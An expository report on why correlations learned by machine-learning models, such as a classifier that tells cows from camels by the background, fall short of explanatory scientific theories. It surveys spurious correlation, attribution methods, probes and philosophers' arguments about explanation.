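# Turning the correlations found by machine learning into theories people can understand, test and extend

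## What a learned model contains and what a theory adds

Machine learning makes predictions by fitting a mathematical function to examples, instead of using rules written by hand. It is now a common tool in the sciences. Mengaldo notes in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2024) that it has sometimes forecast weather and predicted the shapes of proteins better than methods built on human knowledge of the subject. But what the program learns is stored in its parameters, the function's adjustable numbers, of which there may be billions. Such a model is called a black box because people can see its predictions but can't follow how it reached them.

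A scientific theory, by contrast, explains why a pattern holds, so people can use it to work out where else the pattern should appear and what observation would count against it. Turning a fitted function into such an explanation is a separate research problem, which physicists, doctors, economists and mathematicians have worked on with mixed results.

### How training works

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write a model as a function f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as a photograph, θ is the set of parameters, and the function's value is the prediction. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is also a model. Its single parameter is the gravitational constant, which physicists had to measure. A neural network, the kind of function behind most recent AI, can have millions or billions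 of parameters and is flexible enough to approximate a very wide range of relations between input and output.

Training sets the parameters. Developers collect N examples, each an input x_i with its correct answer y_i, and choose a loss function ℓ, which gives a number for how wrong a prediction is. A program then adjusts the parameters to bring the average loss down. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, describes this standard procedure. The quantity to bring down is

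$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_N), y_N)}{N}$$

L(θ) is the average loss on the examples, and training adjusts the parameters to minimize it. The formula has no term for causes or for examples outside the collection.

A small loss on the training examples does not show that a model can predict new ones. A look-up table that stores every training example with its answer makes no errors on them but, as Gambhir and colleagues observe, cannot predict anything new. Developers therefore test a model on examples they kept out of training. If it does well on these, it has captured some regularity that extends beyond the training examples. In that sense it contains an inductive hypothesis, a general rule inferred from particular cases. Unlike a naturalist's hypothesis, which is a sentence that colleagues can dispute, the network's is a long list of numbers.

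Infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the program finds, as Bell and Wang point out in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (2024). Which function it finds depends partly on the program's inductive bias, its tendency to adopt some kinds of rule rather than others.

### Cows, camels and distribution shift

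*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example of what can go wrong, a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its photographs stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the photographs by landscape.

Suppose a rule based on the background identifies the animal correctly in 950 of 1,000 training photos, and a rule based on body shape does so in 900. The developers then try both rules on 1,000 photos from somewhere else, where cows often stand on sand and the background rule is right in only 100.

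| Rule | Correct on the 1,000 training photos | Correct on the 1,000 new photos |
|---|---|---|
| Go by background | 950 (95%) | 100 (10%) |
| Go by body shape | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Training minimises average error, so it favours the background, with an error of 5%, over the shape, with an error of 10%. Letting the model use both cues does not help. If the two cues err independently, they disagree on about 140 of the training photos, and the background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45. The best combined rule therefore follows the background whenever the cues disagree, which makes it the same as using the background alone. Testing on photos from the same collection would not reveal the problem, since the background rule would score about 95% there too.

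A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data people later apply the model to. Most learning algorithms assume that there is no shift. Arjovsky and colleagues add that researchers worsen the problem by shuffling their data before splitting it into training and test sets, because shuffling hides how the data vary from one source to another. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's photos and 90% in another's, that variation is a sign that the link between cows and grass is unstable.

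They also work through a small algebraic case in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The linear formula that best predicts Y from both gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² at 10, the cause gets a weight of 0.09 and the effect gets 0.91, because the effect is the less noisy guide to Y. But these weights change whenever σ² changes, and the prediction goes badly wrong if someone alters X₂ from outside. A formula that uses X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in every setting. It predicts less well on the original data, but it describes how Y comes about.

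Real image classifiers have the same weakness, though in a milder form than the invented one. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested a commercial photo-labelling service. It correctly labelled a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top labels included water and seashore, and not cow. They then trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, which automatically take a picture when an animal passes. Its error was 19% at camera sites it had trained on and 41% at new sites in the same region, with the same kinds of animal. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error at new sites was still more than twice as high, so scenery is probably not the only cause. Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites.

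*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) later reported a larger drop in a model's score, from 84.77% on African wildlife photos to 16.17% on American ones. However, the two collections contain different species, so the change in surroundings cannot explain the whole drop.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, isolate the effect of the background better. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto other scenes, and tested 35 vision models as the scene became less related to the object. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least related scenes. They also showed six of the models images with the object painted out, and these models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 categories. But putting the object on a plain background lowered accuracy by only 12 to 16 points,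 so these models get most of their evidence from the object itself. For some backgrounds, more often human surroundings than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the scene became less related.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) traces this problem to the practice of minimising average error, and argues that neither scaling nor simple further training easily resolves it.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

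The link between cows and grass is a standard example of a spurious correlation. In statistics, the term means a correlation that is not causal but arises by chance or because a third factor affects both variables. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, although changing the tide would not change the brightness. This correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is also stable, and a person might predict the tides reasonably well from night-time brightness.

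Perhaps for this reason, machine-learning researchers rarely follow the statistical definition. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, studied 65 of them closely, and found four other tests in use.

- Relevance: a correlation is spurious if it has nothing to do with the task. Grass is no part of what makes an animal a cow. But the researcher decides what the task is. One photograph in a well-known image collection shows an angler proudly holding up a fish, and only the fish counts as relevant, because the label for that picture is "tench".
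- Generalizability: a correlation is spurious if it fails on new data, as the background rule does. Someone then has to specify which new data, since every correlation fails under some conceivable circumstances.
- Human-likeness: a correlation is spurious if a person would not use it, for example when a network recognises animals by the texture of their fur and ignores their shape. This test fits poorly where developers hope to do better than people.
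- Harmfulness: a correlation is spurious if using it hurts someone. Most nurses are women, and that is a stable fact, yet critics can reasonably object to an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman.

These tests can conflict. A program that screens job applications exactly as human recruiters do would pass the test of human-likeness but could fail the test of harmfulness, because it would reproduce the recruiters' prejudices.

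More formal definitions exist, but *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field has not agreed on one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes that a spurious feature adds information about the answer, beyond what the core features carry, during training but not once the model is in use. The background in the invented example is worse than a feature that adds nothing, because it points to the wrong answer in nine out of ten new photos.

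From here on, "spurious correlation" means a pattern that is predictive in the data at hand, but not for a reason that holds elsewhere. This definition is closest to generalizability, but it emphasizes the reason the pattern holds. The correlation between tides and moonlight is not spurious under this definition, because the moon continues to drive both. *UNMASK* distinguishes the misleading patterns in a data set from the ones a trained model relies on, which may be fewer. Someone has to examine the model to find out which ones it uses.

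### What people look for inside a black box

People who examine the cow classifier may want to know different things. They may want to know which inputs mattered, and the answer is the green areas around the animal. They may want to know how the network computes its answer. Perhaps an early part responds to colour, and a later part adds up the green and compares it with the beige. Or they may want to know why the pattern holds in the world, which is because farmers keep cows on grass and photographers find them there.

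That last answer is not in the model, so inspecting the parameters would not reveal the farmer's role. It is also the most useful answer for anyone deciding where to trust the classifier, because it implies that the rule will fail in a barn, on a beach or at a livestock show. Mengaldo similarly divides the work between interpretability methods, which can recover what data the machine used and occasionally how it used them, and scientists, who have to explain why. Mengaldo acknowledges that if the machine has picked up a spurious correlation, scientists may look for a reason that doesn't exist.

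The vocabulary is unsettled, even within physics. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they find in the model to existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law is just as easy to follow with the wrong gravitational constant, so it is equally interpretable. Astronomers' formulas for the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies, are interpretable because they are simple, but not fully explainable because nobody can say why the halos have that shape.

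Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" to mean translating learned concepts into language that people understand. This includes much of what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability, so the same study could be described by either term. Wetzel and colleagues complain that authors use "interpretation" and "explanation" inconsistently. They also warn that successfully interpreting an algorithm does not necessarily bring any understanding of the phenomenon it models.

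Interpretability here means how well people can follow the way a learned model reaches its outputs. An explanatory theory is a stated account of why a pattern holds, where else it should hold and what would refute it. "Explainability" appears only where a source uses the word.

### Attribution, linear probes and AUROC

An attribution method scores how much each input, or each feature inside the model, contributed to a prediction. The most widely used scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much adding each input changes the prediction. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of "cow" at 50% with no information, 90% from the background alone, 60% from the shape alone and 95% from both. The background adds 40 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second, so it scores 37.5. The shape adds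 10 or 5, so it scores 7.5. The two scores add up to the full rise of 45 points. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls this property completeness.

Scores like these can show that a model depends on grass, but not whether grass has anything to do with being a cow. They also vary with the method used to compute them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a Shapley score of zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs, such as grass and cow-shaped outlines, can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

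To test whether a network encodes a chosen quantity, researchers can record the activity at one layer and train a linear model, called a linear probe, to predict the quantity from it. Physicists could use a probe to check whether a network trained on particle collisions encodes the mass of a jet, which is a spray of particles. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information in a form that a linear model can read. When a probe fails, the information may still be there but encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses this distinction.

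A probe's success does not show that the network uses the information. A probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, since the two are correlated, and later layers may use neither, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. Researchers can test for use by altering the model's activity and checking whether its output changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network built for the purpose, to split a model's activity into separate features, and then removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model depended on flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number that only the probe depended on.

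AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a classifier ranks cases. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a classifier gives three cows (the positive cases) scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two camels scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the cow scores higher in five of the six cow-camel pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

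AUROC lets researchers compare classifiers without first choosing a cut-off score, but it can make a test for something rare look better than it is. A yes-or-no test that catches 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones has an AUROC of 0.9. If 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the test will flag 9 of them along with 99 healthy people. A high AUROC also does not show which cue the classifier relies on. If mismatches are equally common for both animals, the background rule has an AUROC of 0.95 on the training photos, higher than the shape rule's 0.90, but only 0.10 on the new photos.

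## The argument that correlations need explanatory theories

Some researchers conclude from cases like the cow classifier that a pattern found by machine learning is of limited use until someone explains it. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, argues that a trained model is another phenomenon that needs explaining, not an explanation of the original one. The argument for this view combines several older ideas and has five steps.

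1. A rule that fitted past cases need not fit new ones.
2. Many different rules fit the same data equally well, so the data alone do not show which to trust.
3. Large data sets contain correlations that arose by chance.
4. A good explanation gives people a reason to keep one rule over the others, and to judge how far it extends.
5. People can test, pass on and extend only what they can state.

Some of these steps support the conclusion much better than others.

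### Past success and new cases

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Anyone who argues from the past has to assume that the future will resemble it, and the only evidence for that assumption is that it has held so far. As Habaraduwa observes, developers of machine learning models make the same assumption when they expect no distribution shift between training and use.

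This argument has a mathematical counterpart in the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. Averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other. Suppose a lamp with two switches is dark when both are down and lit when either one is up alone, and nobody has tried it with both up. The rule "lit if at least one switch is up" fits these three observations, and so does "lit if exactly one switch is up", as on many staircases, but the first rule gives a lit lamp when both are up and the second a dark one. If every possible wiring is equally likely, any guess about the untried position has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method produced it.

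Real worlds are not equally likely in this way, and machine learning works in many of them. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, therefore reads the theorems more modestly, as a sign that learning from data also requires assumptions that the data do not supply. For a neural network, these assumptions include its inductive bias.

But Hume's argument applies to theories too. Astronomers predict that the sun will die in several billion years, and Habaraduwa rightly says that no one would reach that conclusion from a list of past sunrises. But the astronomers are assuming that nuclear physics will keep working as it does now, and by Hume's argument that assumption is no better justified than the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. So this step shows that a good fit is not enough, but it doesn't show that a theory is any safer.

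### Many rules for one data set

The lamp is a small example of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman imagined a researcher with 30 variables who wants the best formula that uses only five. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas predict almost as well as the best one. Because these formulas use different variables, they suggest different accounts of which variables matter.

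Testing on new data will separate such rules only if the new data include cases on which the rules disagree. In 2022 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, trained the same network several times, changing only the random numbers used at the start. The copies scored almost equally well on ordinary test data but differed noticeably on harder tests, such as photographs with added distortions, or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training set. They called this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method together leave open which of several rules the network will learn.

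Readable formulas have the same problem. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) point out that many distinct equations can fit the same measurements. Programs for symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits given numbers, therefore need some other basis for choosing among them. The measurements don't determine which variables to use either. Mathematicians have proved that no method can recover the separate factors behind a set of observations from the observations alone, because infinitely many sets of factors fit them equally well.

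This is probably the strongest step in the argument, but it shows a need for more information, which does not have to be a theory. A thousand photographs of cows on sand would expose the background rule without any explanation of farming. However, someone first has to think of using sand. New photographs could differ from the old ones in endless ways, and a developer with some idea of why cows and grass go together is much more likely to pick a difference that matters.

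### Chance correlations in large data

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 unrelated variables, which form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If the researcher accepts any correlation so strong that chance would produce it in only one pair in 1,000, there will be about 500 false findings. With 10,000 variables, there would be almost 50 million pairs and about 50,000 false findings, a hundred times as many.

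The mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo made a more general point with Ramsey theory, a branch of mathematics about patterns that must appear in any large enough collection. In the standard example, any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. If one of the six is Ann, the other five include at least three people she knows or at least three she doesn't. If she knows three, either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or the three are all strangers to each other. The same reasoning works if there are three she doesn't know. The proof holds whoever the people are. Calude and Longo applied the theory to databases and showed that, for any chosen size, every large enough database must contain a regular pattern of that size, even if it is filled with random numbers.

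Their result has limited practical force. The number of people needed to guarantee a group rises quickly with the group's size, from six for a group of three to 18 for a group of four. The theorem also shows only that a pattern exists somewhere in the database, not that a learned model would rely on it.

Chance correlations are also the easiest kind to get rid of, and doing so needs no theory. If the researcher takes the 500 pairs that passed and tests them on fresh data by the same standard, on average fewer than one will pass again. The link between cows and grass did not arise by chance, so it would keep passing on fresh photographs from the same farms. The abundance of chance correlations is therefore a good reason to repeat a test, but a weak reason to demand an explanation.

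### Refutable and hard to vary

Karl Popper, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, responded to Hume by giving up on proof. In Popper's account, scientists make bold guesses, work out which observations would refute them, and keep the guesses that survive. But a good theory must be more than refutable. "Animals on grass are cows" is refutable, since one horse in a meadow refutes it, but that doesn't make it a good theory.

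The physicist David Deutsch added a second requirement, that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Habaraduwa repeats Deutsch's example of the Greek myth that explains the seasons by a marriage contract between the god Hades and the daughter of the goddess Demeter. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess, or change the terms of the contract, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for part of the year. This implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, and nobody can remove that implication and keep the rest of the explanation. The explanation applies even to places its inventors never visited, a property Deutsch calls reach, and it would have been refuted if the seasons there had been different.

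By this standard a neural network is very easy to vary. If photographers had found most cows in deserts and most camels on pasture, the same network would have fitted those photographs equally well with different parameters. So its good fit is weak evidence for anything beyond the photographs. The farming explanation is much harder to vary, because it also implies where the link between animal and background should fail.

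But this step has difficulties too, one of which is that it seems to bring back induction. Andrews notes that Popper allowed some hypotheses to be better corroborated than others, and philosophers generally think this commits him to a form of induction. Relying on a theory because it has survived many tests is again a bet that the future will be like the past.

There is also no accepted measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. Researchers often use simplicity instead, preferring the formula with the fewest terms, but the simplest model is not always the truest. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco argue that when data are sparse, a more complex model can better represent the process that produced them, according to Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand's (2022) introduction to a *Minds and Machines* issue on prediction without explanation.

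Philosophers disagree about what an explanation is. In an influential account from the 1940s, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an observation is to deduce it from general laws and starting conditions. Posner and colleagues recount the usual counterexample. Given the angle of the sun, anyone can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Yet the pole's height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse. Because prediction works in both directions, the best linear formula in the example by Arjovsky and colleagues gave most of its weight to an effect of the quantity it was predicting, and little to the cause.

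A better explanation may fit the data less well at first. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) give the example of Galileo's theory of constant gravity, which described the fall of real objects less accurately than Aristotle's rule based on density. Galileo had left out air resistance, which later physicists could add. A program that minimised error on data from falling leaves and stones would have selected Aristotle's rule.

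### What people can do without a statement

As worded, the last step is false. Billions of people can drive and teach their children to drive, although nobody has written down everything a good driver does. Habaraduwa mentions that driving examiners check practical skill and take the rest partly on faith. People can similarly pass on a neural network by copying its parameters, extend it by training it on more examples, and test it by comparing its predictions with what happens.

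A weaker but more plausible version of the argument is that without a statement of the rule, people have to test it case by case. Vinuesa and colleagues draw on a philosophical account in which a person understands a theory if they can use it to reason reliably in new situations without doing the full computation. Someone who knows why cows stand on grass can expect the classifier to have trouble in a barn without testing it there. They can also combine that knowledge with other facts, such as how many months a year Norwegian cows spend indoors. People must be able to use the statement in practice, and researchers can measure whether they do.

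### Ceres and the decision tree

Habaraduwa's main historical example is the asteroid Ceres. In 1801 the Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi observed it 22 times before it disappeared in the glare of the sun, and astronomers wanted to know where to look for it afterwards. Carl Friedrich Gauss took an equation with six adjustable numbers, which together fix the size, shape and orientation of an orbit and the position of the body on it, and adjusted them to fit Piazzi's observations. He used least squares, which looks for the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Training a neural network works on the same principle. In Habaraduwa's view, Gauss's calculation was a tool for prediction, and Kepler's laws of planetary motion gave insight into why Ceres would be where Gauss predicted.

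Gauss's equation for the orbit of Ceres came from Kepler's laws, as Habaraduwa says, so the theory was in the model before Gauss fitted anything. This is why 22 observations of a short stretch of the orbit were enough to predict the rest. A flexible curve without that restriction could have passed just as close to the same 22 points and then gone almost anywhere. So Ceres is not really a case of prediction without theory. It is better evidence that a fit extends further when a theory has fixed the form of the equation, even a theory like Kepler's, which described orbits before Newton explained them.

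Habaraduwa's other example is stronger. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can follow how it reaches an answer. Suppose a bank's tree rejects loan applicants who have lived at their address for less than 14 months. The program chose 14 months because that cut-off separated past borrowers who repaid from those who didn't with the fewest errors. Perhaps moving is expensive and leads to missed payments. Or perhaps people who lose their jobs tend both to move and to miss payments, in which case the rule will wrongly reject people who have moved to start a better job. Every step of the tree is visible, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Habaraduwa concludes that the readable models that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others recommend do not guarantee a good explanation either.

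### Anderson and the end of theory

The bluntest objection to this argument is that prediction is enough. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, made it in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory". His example was Google, which ranked web pages and matched advertisements to them without any theory of why one page was better than another. Anderson thought that, with enough data, scientists could use correlations instead of hypotheses.

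Few working scientists would go that far, but milder versions of this view are common. Andrews quotes a researcher who said in a survey that scientists used to start with a hypothesis and collect data to test it, whereas now the data determine which hypothesis they can find.

Anderson was right about advertising. Google constantly receives new data, so its models can keep up with changes, and a badly chosen advertisement costs very little. Prediction may well be enough under those conditions, but not for someone who wants to intervene, since changing an effect doesn't change its cause, or for someone who has to act before data from the new situation exist.

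An excellent prediction may also leave related questions unanswered. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. Boge and colleagues quote the biophysicist Greg Bowman, who pointed out that AlphaFold2 does not explain how proteins fold. Bowman also listed related problems that remained, such as how a protein's moving parts work and how to design a drug that turns the protein off.

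### Was machine learning ever free of theory?

Andrews objects to Anderson on different grounds, arguing that theory-free learning has never existed and that the contrast between correlations and theories is therefore misleading. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to mean any prior idea about the subject, and finds such ideas at every stage of AlphaFold2. Its developers supplied it with the sequences of related proteins from different species, because biologists knew that if two amino acids far apart in the sequence tend to change together in evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. They designed its architecture specifically to predict protein structure. They also added terms to the loss function that penalise shapes with impossible chemical bonds.

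Andrews's contrasting case comes from single-cell transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in individual cells. Researchers in this field often compress measurements of thousands of genes into a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters of cells. Advocates praise the method as free of human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a known many-dimensional shape. They could not recognise the shape in the resulting plot, which also showed groups that did not exist in the original.

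In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini think that Andrews and others overstate the point. They use "theory" to mean knowledge of a particular science, and they distinguish building a model from using it. To write the standard equations for an epidemic, a modeller has to know that people are susceptible, then infected, then immune or dead. Someone who trains a neural network on hospital records can ignore this and may still get accurate predictions. Termine and colleagues call such work "theory-indifferent" because the builder may use knowledge of the subject but does not need to. They agree with Andrews that scientists cannot use the finished model without such knowledge.

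The two sides disagree partly because they define theory differently. A network builder who knows no medicine still has to decide what counts as a case and what to predict, and those decisions are theory in Andrews's sense but not necessarily in the narrower one. The difference between the assumptions that go into a model and the explanation people hope to get out of it matters more for the argument about correlations. AlphaFold2 contains a good deal of biochemistry but does not explain how proteins fold. Andrews is right that models were never built from data alone. That supports the first two steps of the argument but leaves open whether anyone needs a further theory once the model works.

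### Opacity and the link to the world

The next two objections are about black boxes. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that models fail to give people understanding mainly because of weak evidence that they correspond to the world, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than because they are opaque.

We can understand exactly how a model works without knowing whether it explains the real world. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin that had more than 70% of its neighbours of the other kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters, although each would have accepted being in a minority. Schelling had shown that segregation could arise from mild preferences, but knowing how the coins moved could not establish whether it arises that way in real cities. The first evidence on this, which was limited,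 came about 20 years later from studies of where people prefer to live.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

- A network that identifies skin cancer from photographs gives doctors some understanding, because they already have extensive evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer.
- Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 conditions, but for many of them nobody knows why the signs in the records go with the disease. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of the tests did not single out the people who would develop it. That suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
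- A network that guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites had an AUROC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

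Opacity is the same in all three cases but understanding differs, so Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity explains the difference. Sullivan concedes, however, that a complete black box, where people know only the inputs and outputs, would limit understanding.

The comparison is persuasive, but it also shows why opacity matters. To say that the evidence for a link between the model and the world is weak in the case of the faces, a critic has to know that the network relied on grooming. Sullivan accepts that attribution maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the output, help to establish such facts. So researchers have to find out what the model is using before they can collect evidence for that link. Sullivan's account is compatible with the need for explanatory theories, and adds that a theory needs evidence from outside the model.

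Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that the opacity of deep learning does no harm in some research. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. If scientists use a network only to decide where to look, they don't have to justify its output. Duede gives one example from the mathematics of knots, where a proof establishes the result however the mathematicians got the idea.

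The other example is predicting earthquake aftershocks. Seismologists could predict how large aftershocks would be and how quickly they would die away better than they could predict where they would occur. The best existing theory predicted the locations with an AUROC of 0.583, only a little better than guessing. A neural network reached 0.85. The researchers compared its map of predictions with maps of known physical quantities and found three, all related to stress in the rock, that accounted for nearly all the variation in its output. None of the three was an input or an output of the network, and the researchers found them without examining its internals. In Duede's view, the improved theory is justified on ordinary geophysical grounds, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents those quantities internally.

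In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the earthquake network's score with a model that had only two adjustable parameters. A simple model could have given seismologists the same hint, which weakens the earthquake example as a case for opaque models. It does not refute Duede's logic, since a hint is worth following whatever its source. But both of Duede's examples end with a theory or a theorem that people can state, so they fit the argument for explanations. Duede also agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat the output itself as the finding, as when a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis.

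### Trained parameters as a theory

A more radical possibility is that the learned model is already the theory. Piantadosi (2024) argues this about language in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Noam Chomsky and linguists who follow him explain grammar by abstract rules and principles, and hold that children are born with some of this structure. Piantadosi contends that large language models "implement genuine theories of language" and undermine strong claims about what is innate.

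Linguists replied at once. Katzir rejects the claim in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) object that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models need. They consider how children do this the field's central mystery, which a system that learns from vastly more text has not solved. According to Boge and colleagues, the philosopher Gabe Dupre also objects that the models learn from what people say and write, while linguists want to describe the underlying ability, and the relation between the two is complicated.

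Not everyone takes a side. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) argues that language models learn real aspects of linguistic structure and should change how linguists think, but that dismissing traditional theory wholesale is the opposite extreme. According to Ramchand (2025), the linguist Cristiano Chesi has urged Chomsky's followers to make their theories precise enough to compete with language models on a standard set of data.

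One point in favour of Piantadosi's claim is that a language model gives a probability for any sentence, so researchers can compare it with human judgements and find it wrong. This makes it easier to refute than a loosely worded grammar. But it does less well on Deutsch's test. Developers train networks of much the same design on computer code and music, and if English had different rules, the same network would have learned those instead. Linguists also can't tell from the model's parameters why English has the rules it has. In this report's terms, the trained model is a very good inductive hypothesis about language, but it is not yet an explanatory theory.

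### Extracting a theory or building one in

If people need explanations, they might get them by examining models that already predict well, or they might have to train models differently. Two groups of researchers reached different conclusions about this in 2026.

Vinuesa and colleagues reason that a network that predicts a physical system better than any human theory probably contains useful representations of that system, and they are optimistic that researchers can extract them. They illustrate one procedure with a video of a swinging pendulum. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, reduces each moment of the video to two numbers, the pendulum's angle and how fast the angle is changing. A second program then searches a list of candidate terms for the smallest set that describes how the two numbers change. The result is a short equation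 that a physicist can read. For larger systems, such as turbulent flows, Vinuesa and colleagues recommend Shapley values.

They also warn that an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong. An attribution map, for example, may misrepresent what the network computes, so they want researchers to test explanations as carefully as they test predictions.

Posner and colleagues doubt that trained models contain a theory to extract. Their main objection is that interpretability research explains the model rather than the world. The usual loss function has no term for causes, so training does not push a network to learn them. Studies of trained models of proteins, cells and planetary orbits have had mixed results. From these, they conclude that the problem is often that the model never learned the mechanism, rather than that the model is hard to interpret.

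Opacity is another obstacle to extraction. Boge and colleagues summarise Boge's argument that neural networks are doubly opaque, because people may not know how a network works or what it has learned. A network could rely on a property for which scientists have no concept, and they would have to invent the concept before they could recognise the property in the network.

Posner and colleagues propose Mechanistic World Models, which would have to organise their knowledge as explanations during training. Such a model has four parts.

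- Types, $\mathcal{T}$, are the kinds of quantity involved, such as length, stiffness and force.
- Variables, $Z$, are the particular quantities in the system at hand, each with a type.
- Mechanisms, $\mathcal{M}$, are reusable rules that connect types. One might be that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched.
- Bindings, $S$, attach a mechanism to particular variables. The same spring rule could apply to a car's suspension in one setting and to a kitchen scale in another.

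Training would then minimise

$$\Omega_p(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{M}, Z) + \Omega_c(\{S_e\}) + \sum_{e} L_{\text{pred}}(\mathcal{T}, Z, \mathcal{M}, S_e)$$

where e stands for each setting from which the data come. The last term is the familiar prediction error, added up over the settings. The term Ω_p is a penalty for complicated variables and mechanisms, and Ω_c is a penalty that favours using the same mechanisms in many settings. An ordinary network could learn the suspension and the scale as two unrelated patterns at no extra cost. Here it would pay for the second pattern, so a single rule for both becomes the better solution.

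This is an attempt to turn two marks of a good explanation, simplicity and reach, into quantities that a program can optimise. So far it is mostly a plan. Posner and colleagues compare ten existing methods against six requirements, and none meets more than four. Some work only on game-like problems, and others are hard to scale up.

The plan would not remove the gap between model and world either. A penalty on complexity selects the simplest mechanisms that fit the data, which are not always the real ones. Posner and colleagues accept that nobody has a theory of when such a model would recover the true variables in realistic conditions. They also want the model to propose experiments, which would supply the kind of evidence Sullivan asks for.

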